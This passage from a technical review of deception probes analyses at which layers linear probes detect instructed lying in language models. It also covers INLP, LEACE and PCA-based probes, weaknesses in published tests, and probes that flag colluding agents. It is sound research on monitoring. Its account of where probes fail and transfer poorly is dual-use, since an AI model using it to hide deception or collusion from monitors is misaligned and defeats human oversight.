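| 12B | 48 | 64.6% | 38–98% | 23 (48%) |
| 27B | 62 | 41.9% | 15–98% | 27 (44%) |

In the 4B model, the median peak is near the start of the network and the selected layer is near the end. In the 1B model, the selected layer is the first that the 30% rule allowed. The study correctly states that its data do not falsify the two-thirds rule, since all four intervals overlap the range from 60% to 75%. But a rule that put the peak at 40% or 90% would also pass this test, because both depths lie inside all four intervals.

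### Why a prompt is readable before a fact

The two profiles may differ because the probes detect different things. In the Gemma dataset, the system prompt alone determines the label. In the Qwen dataset, the instruction is worded the same for both classes, and the label depends on whether the option the model has to defend is correct.

Before the first layer, the vector at the last token of a response is only that token's embedding, so the system prompt has not affected it. The first attention step can mix in vectors from earlier positions, including those of the system prompt's instruction to answer falsely. If attention gives that instruction even a small weight, the vector shifts in a similar way in every deceptive example. Logistic regression is good at finding a small, consistent shift among thousands of coordinates, so a probe should be able to detect this one after a few layers. Differences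 in style between honest and deceptive responses, such as an opening "Absolutely!", can reach the last token in the same way.

Telling a right option from a wrong one takes more steps. To judge a definition of "strategic alliance", the model has to combine the words into a concept, retrieve what it learned about that concept in training and compare the two. Each step needs the result of the previous one, which must come from an earlier layer. A probe's accuracy on this label should therefore start near chance and rise only in later layers, as it did in Qwen.

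The Gemma study excluded the first 30% of layers because their scores may have come from the system prompt. Excluding them doesn't remove the problem, because the residual stream carries the trace of the prompt forward, and a probe at 50% or 90% of the depth can use it just as well as one at 15%.

The Qwen and Gemma studies also differ in their questions and responses, so this comparison is not controlled. Testing for both kinds of information in the same model, with the same statements, would give a better comparison.

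### The stages of lying in Llama-2

*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a forum post, comes close to that comparison. It uses simple true and false scientific statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data, keeping only those that the model under study classifies correctly and with high confidence. The model then classifies each statement as true or false, once after an instruction to answer "in an honest manner" and once after an instruction to answer "in a lying manner". The post plots the activations at the last token of the prompt using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

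In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the plots change in three stages:

- At layers 8 to 9, or 25% to 28% of the depth, the activations split into an honest-prompt cluster and a lying-prompt cluster.
- At layers 13 to 14, or 41% to 44%, true statements separate from false ones under both prompts.
- Between about layer 13 and layer 19, the direction from true to false statements under the lying prompt turns around until it points the opposite way from the same direction under the honest prompt.

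The instruction becomes visible about five layers before the truth of the statement does, the same order that the Qwen and Gemma profiles suggest. These depths are not comparable to those of a probe, because a probe may detect a difference some layers before it is large enough to dominate a PCA plot.

In *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, Yang and Buzsaki (2024) report the same three stages in 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found that progress through the third stage predicts whether a model can lie on request. In the forum post's example of a small model, Qwen-1.8b-chat, the two directions stay almost parallel up to the last layer, and the model never lied when told to.

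That prediction is not very surprising, because a model that obeys both instructions has to give opposite answers to the same statement, so any direction that encodes the coming answer has to reverse between the two prompts. If a model ignores the instruction to lie, its answers don't change and the direction doesn't have to reverse. The third stage may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give. The signal can't be just the next word, however, because Llama-2-7b-chat often writes "*wink wink*" or an ellipsis before its false answer. The late layers seem to encode an answer that the model has yet to write.

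The second stage is more relevant to lie detection. Around layer 13, one direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not the model is about to lie. A truth probe fitted there on honest answers should still rank the statements correctly under the lying prompt, because it tracks what the model takes to be true. The same kind of probe fitted at layer 19 would rank them backwards, because by then the direction tracks what the model is going to say.

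Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, ran a similar task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The models labeled statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive prompt, and linear probes predicted the instructed output from the token just before it. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, which are 44% and 50% of the depth. For statements joined by "and" or "or", Llama's peak shifted to layer 16. This would be consistent with a longer computation, but the shift is only two layers.

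Both classes occur under every prompt, so these peaks do not show where probes best detect deception. It's also unclear whether the probes detect the truth of the statement or the model's answer. Llama was right about 97% of the simple affirmative statements under the truthful prompt but only 10% under the deceptive one. Its answers under the deceptive prompt were therefore close to the reverse of the truth, so a probe for one also predicts the other if its sign is changed.

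Long and colleagues argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. They conclude that the factual signal survives and the model only swaps the answer later. But their method section describes a separate probe for each prompt, and each can have its own sign and direction, so high accuracy under all three prompts doesn't show that one boundary works for all of them. Showing this would require fitting the probe under the truthful prompt and testing it, unchanged, under the deceptive one. They do acknowledge that probing can't establish the late swap causally.

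In their PCA plots, true and false statements about cities began to separate around layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. For two sets of more varied claims, the plots showed no separation at any layer, but the trained probes still had some success, so PCA can miss a signal that probes detect.

Other evidence puts the important layers for lying in a much narrower band than the Gemma plateau. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found five layers of Llama-2-70b-chat that mattered most. It identified the same layers by probing, by erasing the concept from the activations, and by patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Yang and Buzsaki's patching experiments also point to a small set of layers and attention heads, all within the third stage. These results are compatible with the Gemma plateau, because a few layers may cause the model to lie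 while a trace of the instruction stays readable across the whole plateau.

*Can LLMs Lie?* instead projects activations onto a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the activations to make a model more or less honest. It finds the strongest lying signal in the deeper layers, especially on the words that make up the lie. A stronger projection doesn't necessarily mean better separation between classes, because activations tend to grow in magnitude with depth. If the spread within each class grows as fast as the gap between them, the separation (d′) stays the same even though the plotted signal gets stronger.

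### Whether the best depth depends on the lie

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether probes work better at two-thirds depth than at an early layer. Using activations from 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, they trained probes on DolusChat, a set of conversations containing invented, omitted and exaggerated claims. They then tested the probes on four parts of *Liars' Bench*. These were the convincing game, the harm-pressure questions with wrong choices, a gender-secret set in which a fine-tuned model hides what it knows about the user's gender, and a second harm-pressure set in which the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

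| Test set | Logistic probe, 20% depth | Logistic probe, 66% depth | Trained on the test set's own kind of data, 20% | Same, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, wrong choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset, and that the harm-pressure sets are easier to separate at the early layer. They suggest that deeper layers may abstract away the surface features that probes use at the early layer.

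The information is still present in the deeper layer, at 66%. On the wrong-choice set, reversing the sign of that layer's probe turns its AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69, so it separates the classes better than the early layer does at 0.64. The probe fails there because the sign it learned from DolusChat is wrong for this set. The last two columns show probes trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half, reading the token after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. With matching training data, the deeper layer was as good as the early one or slightly better on all four sets. The low AUROC is therefore evidence more about how far a direction learned on one kind of lie carries over to others than about where the signal is located.

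Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths, which is too few to locate a peak. A peak at 45%, like those in Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2, would fall between them. Moustafa and colleagues took one of the depths, 66%, from Boxo and colleagues, who reported a decline in later layers. They describe that decline as sharp, although Boxo and colleagues call it slight.

### How picking the best layer inflates the score

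Many papers report the score of the best layer. If researchers choose that layer by its score on the test examples, luck inflates the score. The same thing happens when Natarajan and colleagues choose the best prompt for each test set.

Suppose a model has 48 layers and none carries any signal. On 400 balanced test examples, each probe has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 48 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would reach 55% to 56%. Someone who tested only that layer might mistake this for a weak but real signal. With 100 test examples, the best layer would reach about 61%.

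Probes on different layers tend to make the same mistakes, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the probes are tested on the same examples. If the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the best of the 48 layers would reach only about 52.5%.

Measurements from outside deception research fit this smaller figure. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which studies what models represent about the characters in words, divides its data into three folds and tests each fold using the layer that did best on the other two. The resulting accuracy differed from that of the layer that looks best on all the data by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task, with 12 layers to choose from in each model.

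Choosing the best-scoring layer can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models usually have more layers and so more chances for a lucky score. In its preliminary runs, the character study probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates. It later switched to 12 evenly spaced layers for every model. The distortion is probably small. Going from 26 layers to 62, as in the Gemma 3 family, raises the expected maximum score by about 0.35 standard deviations, which is less than one percentage point with 400 independent test examples.

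Selecting the best layer barely inflates the score of a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.999, because the maximum is 1. However, which layer comes out best is close to arbitrary, as the Gemma bootstrap shows. The inflation matters more for probes that score between 50% and 70%, where one or two points can be a large part of the apparent effect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer with separate validation data or by fixing the depths in advance. *Telling FIBS* fixes the depths, using the same six relative depths in every model.

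### How directions change between layers

Two probes at different layers can score equally well and still use different directions. The usual measure of how different they are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two probe directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Probes from different layers can be compared this way because all layers write to the same residual stream, with the same coordinates. The baseline is the cosine between two random directions, which in a space with 4,096 dimensions is about 0, give or take 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between the probes at layers 20 and 30 would be far above chance, even though the angle between them would be 73°.

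The turn in Llama-2-7b-chat is a change in the angle between two directions within the same layer, one from each prompt. The forum post reports that their cosine goes from almost 1 through 0 to negative values across the network. Rotation across layers is a different measurement, which compares the direction for a single label, such as honest against deceptive, at two different depths.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives indirect evidence that the deception direction rotates across layers. The paper took probes trained on one kind of deception, moved their weights to the layer that worked best for another kind, and tested them on that second kind. This lowered the mean AUROC by 0.089 in the 12B model and by 0.161 in the 27B model. Refitting the probes at the new layer, on the original training data, recovered 0.041 and 0.133 of the loss, so weights fitted at one layer evidently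 don't work very well at another. The probes were already doing badly in these tests across kinds of deception, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary use.

A probe's fitted weights can rotate between two layers even if the model represents deception the same way at both. With ample data, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. If a layer adds information unrelated to deception, Σ changes but δ doesn't, so the weights rotate away from the new noise.

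In the earlier example, two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 and deception shifts only the first. If the correlation is −0.8 at a later layer, the best weights change from (1, −0.8) to (1, 0.8). The cosine between these weight vectors is 0.22, so the fitted direction turns by 77° even though the mean difference is unchanged.

Because the direction turns between layers, a probe fitted at the earlier layer works less well at the later one. Its AUROC there is 0.80, compared with 0.99 for a refitted probe and 0.92 for the mean difference.

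Noise in the fit also produces some rotation. When there are more coordinates than examples, many different weight vectors separate the training data, and small changes in the activations can change which one the fit selects. Two probes fitted at the same layer on different halves of the data will therefore have a cosine similarity below 1. Rotation between layers is evidence of a difference between them only if it exceeds the rotation between two such probes. Comparing the difference between class means at each layer would also show whether the class means have moved.

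### Combining several layers

If probes at different layers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Suppose K probes each have the same d′, with scores scaled to the same spread, and any two have noise with correlation ρ. The gap between the class means is the same in the average as in each probe, but the variance of the noise falls to (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The average therefore has

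d′ × √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

If probes on five layers each have a d′ of 2 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, combining them raises d′ to 2.18 and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94. With a correlation of 0.3, d′ rises to 3.0 and AUROC to 0.98. Combining five neighbouring layers should help less than combining five spread through the network, because neighbouring layers have nearly the same activations.

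A threshold on an ensemble's average across several layers also depends less on any one layer, which could help with the sensitivity to layer choice that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found on insider trading.

*Telling FIBS* builds such an ensemble from its linear probes at six depths. It rescales the activations at each layer so that deeper layers with longer activation vectors are less likely to dominate the combined score. All six probes stop training at the same point, where the average loss on validation data is lowest, so the test data don't affect when training stops.

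*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses probes to score each AI agent in a group for deception, then combines the scores to detect agents that are secretly working together. It compares an ensemble, which uses logistic regression over five neighbouring layers, with other kinds of probe. On kinds of collusion absent from the training data, the ensemble had a mean AUROC of 0.72 with Qwen3-32B, 0.87 with Llama-3.1-70B and 0.78 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. A probe with an attention mechanism reached 0.60, 0.73 and 0.60 on the same models, and a small neural network reached 0.56, 0.77 and 0.68. With GPT-OSS-20B, the attention probe did better than the ensemble, at 0.64 against 0.60. The other probes differ from the ensemble in the type of classifier as well as the number of layers, and their scores are averages over single layers, so the comparison doesn't show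 how much of the gain comes from combining layers.

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) report larger gains. They find that probe directions rotate gradually from layer to layer, and that multi-layer ensembles raise AUROC by 29% on insider trading and by 78% on the harm-pressure set where the model denies hazardous knowledge. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, a relative rise of 78% means the single-layer probe scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing (0.5). It may have scored much lower. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.14 on that set at 20% of the model's depth, and a 78% rise from there would give 0.25, far worse than guessing.

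If every probe ranks lies below honest answers, averaging away noise can't correct the ranking. If the ensemble scores well above 0.5 on denied knowledge, some of its layers must have had a direction with the right sign, and its weighting must have favoured those layers. For a monitor, the percentage matters less than whether the ensemble could favour those layers without labelled examples of that kind of lie.

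## How many directions carry the signal

Probes at different layers use different directions, and even within a single layer, more than one direction can separate deceptive responses from honest ones. Monitoring one direction would be enough if a model represented deception only along that direction, but if it used many, a probe might catch some kinds of deception and miss others. Published estimates of the number of directions range from zero to nearly a hundred, largely because the methods measure different things.

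### Removing one direction at a time

The highest counts come from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the activations and their labels. Call its weight vector w₁.
2. Remove the component along w₁ from every activation by replacing h with P₁h, where P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ/(w₁ᵀw₁) and I is the identity matrix.
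3. Fit a new classifier to the changed activations, which gives w₂, and remove that direction in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

After n rounds, the procedure has multiplied each activation by P = Pₙ…P₂P₁. The removed directions are all perpendicular to one another. After the first round, no activation has a component along w₁, so adding a multiple of w₁ to the new weights wouldn't change any score. A penalty on large weights therefore keeps w₂ perpendicular to w₁, and in later rounds it keeps each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

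Boxo and colleagues applied INLP to activations from language models arguing for right and wrong exam answers. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and after nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. They conclude that the larger models have tens to hundreds of directions related to deception. They also present INLP as a check that the probes detect deception and not features correlated with it.

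### Why the count is not a number of features

A single difference between two classes can keep INLP going for many rounds. Suppose activations have two coordinates and both classes are normally distributed, with

δ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 4)

Deception shifts both coordinates by 1. The first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The classes differ only by this shift in the mean.

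The best linear probe uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ = (1, 1/4), or (4, 1) after rescaling. It weights the first coordinate more heavily because it is less noisy. The probe's separation is d′ = √(1 + 1/4) = 1.12, which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.56), or 71%.

INLP now removes the direction (4, 1), leaving only the perpendicular direction (1, −4). The shift along that direction is (1 − 4)/√17 = −0.73, and the standard deviation is √((1 + 16 × 4)/17) = 1.96. A second probe therefore has a d′ of 0.37 and an accuracy of 57%, which is above chance, so INLP finds two directions even though the classes differ by a single shift.

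The second probe works because INLP removed the direction the first probe used to score the activations, rather than δ, the direction in which the classes differ. Removing δ would have left only the direction (1, −1). The two classes have the same mean along that direction and equal covariances, so their distributions along it are identical and no second probe could do better than guessing.

In this model, with unlimited data, each new probe is the best direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. Solving for these directions shows that the first k probes span the same space as the vectors Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. The procedure stops once some linear combination of these vectors equals δ. The number of rounds therefore equals the number of different variances among the principal directions of the noise, counting only the directions along which δ has a component.

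If the noise has the same variance in every direction, INLP stops after one round. The example has two variances, 1 and 4, so INLP takes two rounds. Adding a third coordinate with the same shift and a variance of 16 produces three probes, with accuracies of 72%, 59% and 53%. In a residual stream with thousands of coordinates and unequal variances, INLP could run for thousands of rounds, although the later probes' accuracies would be too close to chance to distinguish from it.

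The number of directions found also depends on when researchers stop looking. With 100 test examples, an accuracy of 57% is about one and a half standard deviations above chance, so a researcher might stop after the first round. With 1,000 examples, the same accuracy is more than four standard deviations above chance, so the researcher would count a second direction in the same activations.

Small training sets also raise the count. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each, and deception produces a single shift with d′ = 3. With unlimited data, one round would remove all of this shift. But a mean difference estimated from 100 examples of each class lies about 72° from the true one, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up. Removing the estimated direction lowers d′ only from 3 to 2.85, which leaves most of the signal for later rounds.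 Boxo and colleagues report 400 arguments per model in their analysis of how well the models followed instructions. If their probes used a similar number, this effect could account for many of the rounds.

The original gender experiment illustrates the problem because a single direction defined its labels. Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and scored 150,000 words along the resulting direction. They took the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the two gendered groups perfectly at first, and INLP reduced its accuracy to 49.3% over 35 rounds. They concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

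They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions. They attribute the gap to subtle ways of encoding gender that people would not think of. Correlations between the coordinates of the word vectors would also produce a gap. If the vectors are roughly normally distributed with covariance matrix S, choosing words by their score along a direction v produces groups whose means differ along Sv. Removing v then leaves most of that difference in place unless v and Sv point in similar directions.

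### One dimension is enough for two classes

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments but removed a different direction, the difference between the class means. This single projection did what had taken INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

INLP's extra rounds also raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human similarity judgments from 0.373 to 0.489, while the single projection left it at 0.373. When they added projections along random directions, the correlation improved as much as it had under INLP. The improvement was therefore a side effect of removing many dimensions and had nothing to do with gender.

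*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why one projection is enough. It proves that for linear predictors and any convex loss, including the logistic loss used to train probes, a constant predictor is optimal if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

Under a convex loss, a linear probe can beat a constant prediction only if the class means differ. The probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so classes with the same mean have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score, and a constant prediction there does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a small step from zero weights along δ, the difference between the means, lowers the logistic loss, so a probe that uses the activations beats a constant.

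A linear map P therefore erases a two-class label from the activations if and only if Pδ = 0. Removing one dimension is always enough for two classes, and k classes require removing at most k − 1. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, using labels for 18 parts of speech. Their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

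There are many ways to remove δ, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes it comes to

r(h) = h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ)/(wᵀδ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the mean over all examples. LEACE scores each activation along the best probe direction w, but subtracts a multiple of δ. INLP both scores and subtracts along w. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE scores along (4, 1) and subtracts along (1, 1), which moves both class means to the same point. INLP subtracts along (4, 1) and leaves the means 0.73 apart.

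The guarantee applies to the examples used to estimate the means. On new data, removing an estimate of δ that is 72° off would leave most of the true difference in place.

Equal means also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on the limits of concept erasure, points out. Suppose every honest response scores 0, while 90% of deceptive responses score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a deceptive response outranks an honest one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would miss this direction because its loss heavily penalises the few deceptive responses at −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its examples. They propose a kind of multidimensional median instead, but did not test it because it takes too much computation in spaces with hundreds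 of dimensions.

### Why INLP can't rule out correlated features

INLP uses only activations and labels. If deceptive arguments in a dataset were longer than honest ones, length could produce the same δ and Σ as in the example above, and INLP would find the same two directions with the same accuracies. INLP could also find 100 directions for length, just as it could for deception. The INLP results of Boxo and colleagues are therefore not evidence that their probes avoid correlated features.

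A high count doesn't show that there are many such features either. Nor does the LEACE result show that there is only one. Suppose deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in length, in how much they hedge and in whether the model believes the claim. If each feature shifts the activations along its own direction, the mean difference is the sum

δ = δ_length + δ_hedging + δ_disbelief

Removing this one vector makes all three features useless for linearly predicting the label across the whole dataset, although the model represents them separately. One dimension is enough for any two-class label, so its being enough for deception doesn't show how many features are involved. To separate the features, researchers need examples in which they vary independently, such as long honest arguments and short deceptive ones.

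Moustafa and colleagues also used INLP, training probes on DolusChat before and after it and testing them on *Liars' Bench*. They don't state the number of rounds. The scores barely changed. At 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, for example, AUROC on the convincing game was 0.84 before and 0.82 after. They take this to suggest that deception is partly distributed over many directions. But the scores would also have barely changed if there were a single shift, δ, and the fitted directions were far from it, because INLP would then have removed little of the shift.

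### Probes on principal components

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses PCA to keep only the k directions along which the activations vary most, then fits a logistic regression to the activations' coordinates along those directions. The table gives the AUROC on the paper's factual questions for the four Gemma 3 models.

| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
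| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| No reduction | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With one component, AUROC is between 0.61 and 0.80. With five, it exceeds 0.90 in every model. According to the study's text, two models exceed 0.90 with three components, but in the reported numbers only the 4B model does. The study concludes that these results decisively reject the hypothesis of a single deception direction.

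That doesn't follow, because a probe on k components still uses one direction. If V is the matrix whose columns are the top k components, the probe computes Vᵀh and takes a weighted sum of the result with weights c. Its score is

c·(Vᵀh) = (Vc)·h

which is the projection of h onto the single vector Vc (times its length). Increasing k gives the probe more directions to choose from, but it still chooses only one. The last row of the table shows that, for these questions, one direction is enough for an almost perfect ranking.

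The one-component result tests whether the direction of greatest variance is also good for detecting deception. There's little reason to expect this, since most of the variation between activations has other causes, such as the topic of the question. Suppose deception shifts one coordinate by 4, and that coordinate otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. Three other coordinates are unrelated to deception but have a standard deviation of 10. PCA ranks those three first, so a probe on up to three components has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the fourth component raises it to 0.998. Varying the number of components would therefore suggest that the probe needs four dimensions, although only one coordinate carries the signal.

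The table still shows that much of the signal lies among the directions of greatest variance, since five components are enough to reach 0.90 and the Gemma models' activations have between 1,152 and 5,376 coordinates. This makes sense if an instruction to lie changes the activations a lot.

The 27B model doesn't fit well with the study's further conclusion that probes combine many features that are each too weak to stand out. Its AUROC rises from 0.819 with three components to 0.990 with five, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from 1.3 to 3.3 in the two-Gaussian model. The fourth and fifth components therefore add more to d′ than the first three combined.

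The study finds little benefit from a nonlinear classifier and concludes that the signal is linear. A small neural network on the same activations scores between 0.998 and 1.000. But the linear probe is already so close to a perfect score that a nonlinear classifier could hardly do better, so the comparison mainly confirms that the dataset is easy for a linear probe.

### A permutation test that may be unable to find anything

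The study then tested how many components are statistically significant. It computed the difference between the deceptive and the honest activation for each pair of examples and applied PCA to these difference vectors. To estimate how much variance the components would have by chance, it repeated the PCA 1,000 times, each time flipping the sign of each vector at random. A component counts as significant if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the variances from the flipped data.

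No component passed the test, which the study ran on all four models with the datasets pooled, and on each dataset separately for the 4B and 27B models. The ratio in the table is the variance of the first component divided by the 95th percentile, so a significant component would have a ratio above 1.

| Dataset | 4B: variance in first component | 4B: ratio | 27B: variance in first component | 27B: ratio |
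|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 16.2% | 0.860 | 90.2% | 0.989 |
| Role-play | 86.7% | 0.998 | 70.7% | 0.991 |
| MASK set | 79.8% | 0.798 | 61.4% | 0.985 |
| Pooled | 84.6% | 0.985 | 76.1% | 1.000 |

The study takes this to mean that deception doesn't form a significant linear subspace. But flipping signs hardly affects what PCA measures. Call the difference vectors Δ₁, …, Δₙ. Without centring, PCA finds the principal directions of the second-moment matrix

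M = (1/n) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

where Σᵢ means a sum over all pairs. Replacing Δᵢ with −Δᵢ leaves ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Every flipped dataset therefore has exactly the same matrix M and the same components as the real one. The ratio is always 1, and no component can ever be significant.

PCA usually centres the data by subtracting the mean. It is unclear from the paper's main text and appendix whether the study did this, but centring would make the test even worse. Let m be the mean of the difference vectors, i.e. the mean difference between deceptive and honest activations. Centring the real data gives the matrix M − mmᵀ, which removes the shift that a mean-difference probe uses. In the flipped data, the vectors have random signs along this shift and their mean is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. The real components are then at most about as large as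 the flipped ones, and a stronger shared shift can only widen the gap between them.

The test can miss a single direction even in the extreme case where deception shifts every activation by the same vector. If that vector has length 3 and the noise in the difference vectors has a variance of 1 in each direction, then with plenty of data the first component of the flipped data has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Centring removes the shift from the real data, so their first component has a variance of only 1. The ratio of real to flipped variance is 0.1, and the test reports no significant component.

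The published ratios match the centred version, since most are slightly below 1 and none is above it. The ratio of 0.798 for the MASK set in the 4B model would then mean that subtracting the mean lowered the variance of the first component by about a fifth. That would be evidence of a substantial shared shift, which is the opposite of the study's interpretation.

A valid test could use the same random sign flips but compare the length of m instead of the variances. Flipping signs will make the mean much shorter if there is a shared shift, but shouldn't systematically shorten it otherwise. To look for structure beyond the mean, researchers could shuffle each coordinate separately across examples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates that PCA detects. A significant component might still have nothing to do with deception, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate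 the variance.

### Truth and polarity

The question of how many directions carry the signal makes more sense when the data have more than two groups. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), as summarised by Moustafa and colleagues, found that truth probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated. For example, "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe may fail to separate falsehood from negation. Bürger and colleagues project activations onto a plane with one direction for truth and one for polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated).

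A simple model shows how such a failure can arise. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the average activation is t·a + t·p·b, where a and b are perpendicular vectors. True and false statements then differ by 2(a + b) when they're affirmative and by 2(a − b) when they're negated. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements uses the direction a + b. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

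(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

If a and b are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If b is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements uses the direction a and works for both.

In this model, the means of true and false statements differ by 2a across the whole dataset, so removing a makes truth linearly unpredictable in the dataset as a whole. But after this removal, the means still differ by 2b among affirmative statements alone, and a probe trained on those statements could still detect truth. Ravfogel and colleagues noted the same limitation for gender, which might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. For deception, the number of directions would be the number of independent mean differences across separate groups,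 such as fabrications, omissions and lies told under pressure.

A linear classifier in the two-dimensional truth–polarity plane still uses a single direction, for the same reason that a linear probe on principal components does. The benefit comes from restricting that direction to a plane in which training on varied statements has separated truth from polarity.

### Cones

In another account, truth or deception occupies a cone. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* takes this idea from Yu and colleagues (2025), who studied how models represent factual statements. A cone consists of all combinations

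a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where each g is a direction in activation space. In a subspace the coefficients can also be negative. If g₁ stands for fabrication, the cone hypothesis allows a response to shift along g₁, along some other deception direction, or along both at once, but a shift along −g₁ would not count as deceptive.

If deceptive responses were equally likely to shift along g and along −g, their mean would be the same as that of honest responses. By the theorem in *LEACE*, logistic regression would then do no better than a constant prediction, though a nonlinear score such as (g·h)² could still detect the deception. If the shifts instead lie in a cone, a single linear probe can detect several kinds of deception as long as some direction has a positive projection on all of them.

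Poor transfer between two kinds of deception, even an AUROC far below 0.5, is evidence against the direction learned from one kind but doesn't rule out a single direction that works for both. For example, two kinds of deception might each shift activations by 4 standard deviations, in directions 120° apart, with equal noise in all directions. A probe along the first direction detects the first kind with an AUROC of 0.998. The second kind shifts that probe's score by 4 × cos 120° = −2 standard deviations, so its AUROC on that kind is 0.08. But a probe halfway between the two directions gets a shift of +2 for each kind and an AUROC of 0.92 on both.

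*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* outlines two planned tests for distinguishing cones from subspaces. The first would check whether the difference vectors point mostly to one side. The second would compare PCA with non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds vectors only from positive combinations. The paper describes these tests as not meaningful because the permutation test had found no significant components, and it calls the cone hypothesis inconclusive. If the permutation test can't detect components even when they exist, its result doesn't justify dropping the tests, and the question remains open.

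### Linear, subspace and nonlinear probes compared

Moustafa and colleagues compared several kinds of probe directly, with the same training and test sets as in their comparison of depths. The probe called Truth2D uses the truth–polarity plane. The polynomial probe adds products of pairs of coordinates to a linear score,

f(h) = wᵀh + hᵀWh + b

with restrictions on the matrix W to limit the number of parameters. In the table, the Mistral scores are averages over the four test sets at two depths. The Gemma 2 27B scores are averages over the same test sets at one depth, about 67%.

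| Probe | Form of the score | Mistral, mean AUROC | Gemma 2 27B, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | linear | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | linear | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Truth2D | linear, within a plane | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| After INLP | linear, with earlier directions removed | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Polynomial | quadratic | 0.42 | 0.56 |

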